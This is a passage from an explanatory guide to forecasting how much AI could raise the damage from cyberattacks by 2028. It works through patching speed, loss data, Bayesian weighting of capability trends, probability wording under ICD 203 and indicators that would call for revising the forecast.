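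Reports from the NCSC show that the number of exploited flaws and the number of attacks need not rise together. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI. These statements are compatible if AI partly replaced other tools in attacks that would have happened anyway.

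### The speed of patching

AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2018–2019, but five days in 2023. Defenders are much slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

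A rough calculation shows how much more attackers could gain from speed. Suppose that organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 55 days. After $t$ days, the share still exposed is

$$2^{-t/55}$$

That leaves 45% of machines unpatched after 63 days and 94% after five. So the share exposed at the start of an attack roughly doubled before models like Mythos existed. If AI let attackers start on day zero, that share would rise only from 94% to 100%. In practice, more machines go unpatched for years than this calculation implies, but exposure still can't exceed 100%. AI can therefore add more damage by increasing the number of flaws or attackers than by making attackers faster.

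By the same formula, if defenders fixed half of the vulnerable machines every 27.5 days instead of every 55, total exposure over time would halve, which would cancel a doubling of exploited flaws. AI can help to find and write the fixes, but somebody still has to install them, often on systems that a hospital or factory can't easily switch off.

The NCSC predicts in its annual report, which Martin describes, that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can change them. It also finds current AI attack tools easy to detect, and thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But Dave Chismon, one of its senior officials, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't ready. A two-year forecast has to give the short term a lot of weight.

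### Losses

Good data on losses are hard to find. The FBI publishes the losses that Americans report from internet crime, which rose from $2.7 billion in 2018 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Over each two-year span in that period, they grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. If they double again by 2028, an analyst can't attribute all of the increase to AI, because doubling in two years was normal before AI could carry out cyberattacks. Most of these losses also come from fraud, and better reporting may explain some of the growth.

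Ransomware is closer to the kind of attack that AISI tests. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid attackers about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than in 2023. AI improved greatly that year, but factors such as police action and more victims refusing to pay outweighed any help it gave attackers. Payment totals leave out the cost of closed factories and cancelled operations, which is often far larger.

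In January 2024, NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but nobody can properly score the forecast because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without AI. To avoid the same problem, a forecaster should choose a source of loss data now and write down how fast losses would grow without better AI. Even then, a forecast of $M$ will be harder to settle than a forecast of a test score.

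### Weighing the trend against a break

The next step is to combine two possible futures. In one, the cyber ability of the best models keeps improving through 2028 at least as fast as it has since early 2025. In the other, it slows down. If $w$ is the probability that the trend holds, the chance of any value of $M$ is

$$P(M) = w\,P(M \mid \text{holds}) + (1-w)\,P(M \mid \text{breaks})$$

This is called a mixture. Todd often assumed a moderate trend between the two instead, which leaves out both the mild outcome and the severe one.

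The weight on each method should change with the evidence, according to Bayes' rule. The new odds that the trend holds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the trend holds divided by its probability if the trend breaks.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sceptical analyst starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the trend holds, which is a probability of 30%. (Laplace's rule would give 60% to a trend that has lasted two years and has to last two more.) The analyst then makes three independent observations, each twice as likely if the trend holds:

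$$\frac{3}{7} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{24}{7}$$

Odds of 24 to 7 are a probability of 77%, so after three fairly weak pieces of evidence, an initially sceptical forecaster now expects the trend to continue.

That calculation depends heavily on the pieces of evidence being independent. Three real pieces of evidence are GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy, its results in Irregular's tests, and OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest category. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. The evidence comes from three organisations but concerns only two closely related models from one developer. Once an analyst knows that GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy every time, good results elsewhere are much less surprising.

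To allow for this, the analyst should ask how likely each new observation was given the earlier ones. Suppose the first is twice as likely if the trend holds. Someone who already knew about it might expect each of the others with a probability of 90% if the trend holds and 75% if it breaks. Their likelihood ratios are then only 1.2:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 2 \times 1.2 \times 1.2 \approx \frac{8.6}{7}$$

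The probability is now 55% instead of 77%. If the later observations had added no information, it would be 46%. A strong result from another developer would justify a higher ratio, but not the full ratio if both developers used similar methods and chips.

Forecasters' opinions can overlap in the same way. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. Forecasts from five people who have read the same AISI report shouldn't count as five independent observations.

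Some striking evidence, such as the doubling of recorded vulnerabilities, should hardly change the weight given to each method. The doubling would probably have happened with the models of spring 2026 even if AI progress had stopped there. It belongs in the estimate of harm, and using it again as evidence about the trend would count it twice.

### The combined forecast

The analyst also needs a distribution for the damage multiplier in each future. The figures below are illustrative, but the evidence limits the shape of the distributions. If the trend breaks, attackers will still get today's best abilities in cheaper and more widely available models, so some increase in damage remains likely. If the trend holds, slow adoption and better defences could still keep the increase small.

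| Damage multiplier | If the trend holds | If the trend breaks | Combined, with 55% on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 20% | 45% | 31% |
| 1.25 to 2 | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Above 4 | 15% | 3% | 10% |

The median multiplier is about 1.6, and the chance that AI at least doubles the damage is 32%. If a third of the lowest band is below 1, an 80% range runs from no change to a fourfold increase. A narrow range would be hard to defend because a single attack like NotPetya could substantially change a two-year total.

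The forecast depends more on how capability turns into harm than on whether the trend holds. Raising the weight on the trend from 30% to 77% raises the chance of at least doubling from 24% to 38%. The table puts the chance of doubling at 45% if the trend holds. With the weight kept at 55%, changing that figure to 20% lowers the combined chance to 18%, and changing it to 70% raises the combined chance to 45%. The analyst would therefore learn more from better data on losses and patching than from another impressive test result.

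Sarma and colleagues add that officials use forecasts more when these show how a decision would change the outcome. The analyst could therefore repeat the calculation for a country where organisations patch twice as fast. The difference between the two results would give a minister an estimate of what faster patching could achieve.

### Reporting the result

US intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary for probability, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a rulebook for analytic standards.

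| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, it is "unlikely" that AI will at least double the damage, and "very unlikely" that it will more than quadruple it. Both terms are correct, but "unlikely" could easily lead a reader to ignore a risk of almost one in three, so the forecast should give the number next to the word.

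British agencies use a similar scale with slightly different bands. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" on that scale that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A single such attack would make the forecast true, even if AI had added nothing to total damage, so a planner also needs an estimate of how much damage AI will add.

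ICD 203 also tells analysts not to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Here is a short version of the example forecast that follows the rule:

> AI is unlikely (about 32%) to make cyberattacks at least twice as damaging over the two years to December 2028. The 80% range runs from no change to a fourfold increase. Confidence in this estimate is low. The estimate depends mainly on how much harm attackers can do with better tools while organisations remain slow to patch.

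### Evidence that should force a revision

A forecaster should write down in advance which events would change the estimate, and which part of it they would change.

| Indicator | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A model takes over a range as hard as Zero Energy while a security team responds | Raise the chance of large damage if the trend holds |
| An open-weight model takes over Zero Energy | Move attackers' access to the present |
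| No developer's models improve on the hardest cyber tests for six months | Lower the weight on the trend |
| Attackers exploit well over 1.4% of newly recorded flaws | Raise the harm in both futures |
| Organisations halve the time they take to patch | Lower the harm in both futures |
| Losses outgrow the range set by earlier years | Raise the harm, after checking for one unusually large attack |

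The next version of AISI's Zero Energy will help with the first of these, because it will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around once inside.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two broader triggers for reconsidering any forecast that assumes slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The software trigger is close. If "several weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, the fastest of METR's published trends reaches that length in early December 2026 and the slowest in September 2027. These dates assume a 50% success rate on tidy tasks, so a stricter reading of the trigger would give later dates. The research trigger is harder to check because no laboratory publishes the share of its research done by AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's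 speed-up, but this doesn't show that AI does 80% of the research.

Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to work as automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. Such thresholds can also become obsolete quickly. In early 2026, they described models in their own list of indicators as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. By December that was out of date, at least for simulated networks without active defenders. When a trigger is met, the analyst should therefore redo the calculation, and officials should decide how to respond to the result.

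### Common errors

- Applying a deployment base rate, such as the failure rate of company AI projects, to a capability question, such as whether a model can break into a network.
- Treating a test result as a rate of harm. Twelve takeovers in twelve runs don't mean that an attacker would succeed against every company, or even most companies.
- Counting one trend as several, when a single new model has raised many benchmark scores at once.
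- Quoting a share without its total, as with the steady 1.4% of exploited flaws.
- Blaming AI for all growth in losses, when losses were already growing quickly.
- Forecasting only the attackers' side. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and how fast they install the fixes may matter more than which model comes out next.
- Taking a lack of attacks as proof that the capability doesn't exist. Attackers may not have the model yet, or may have no reason to use it.
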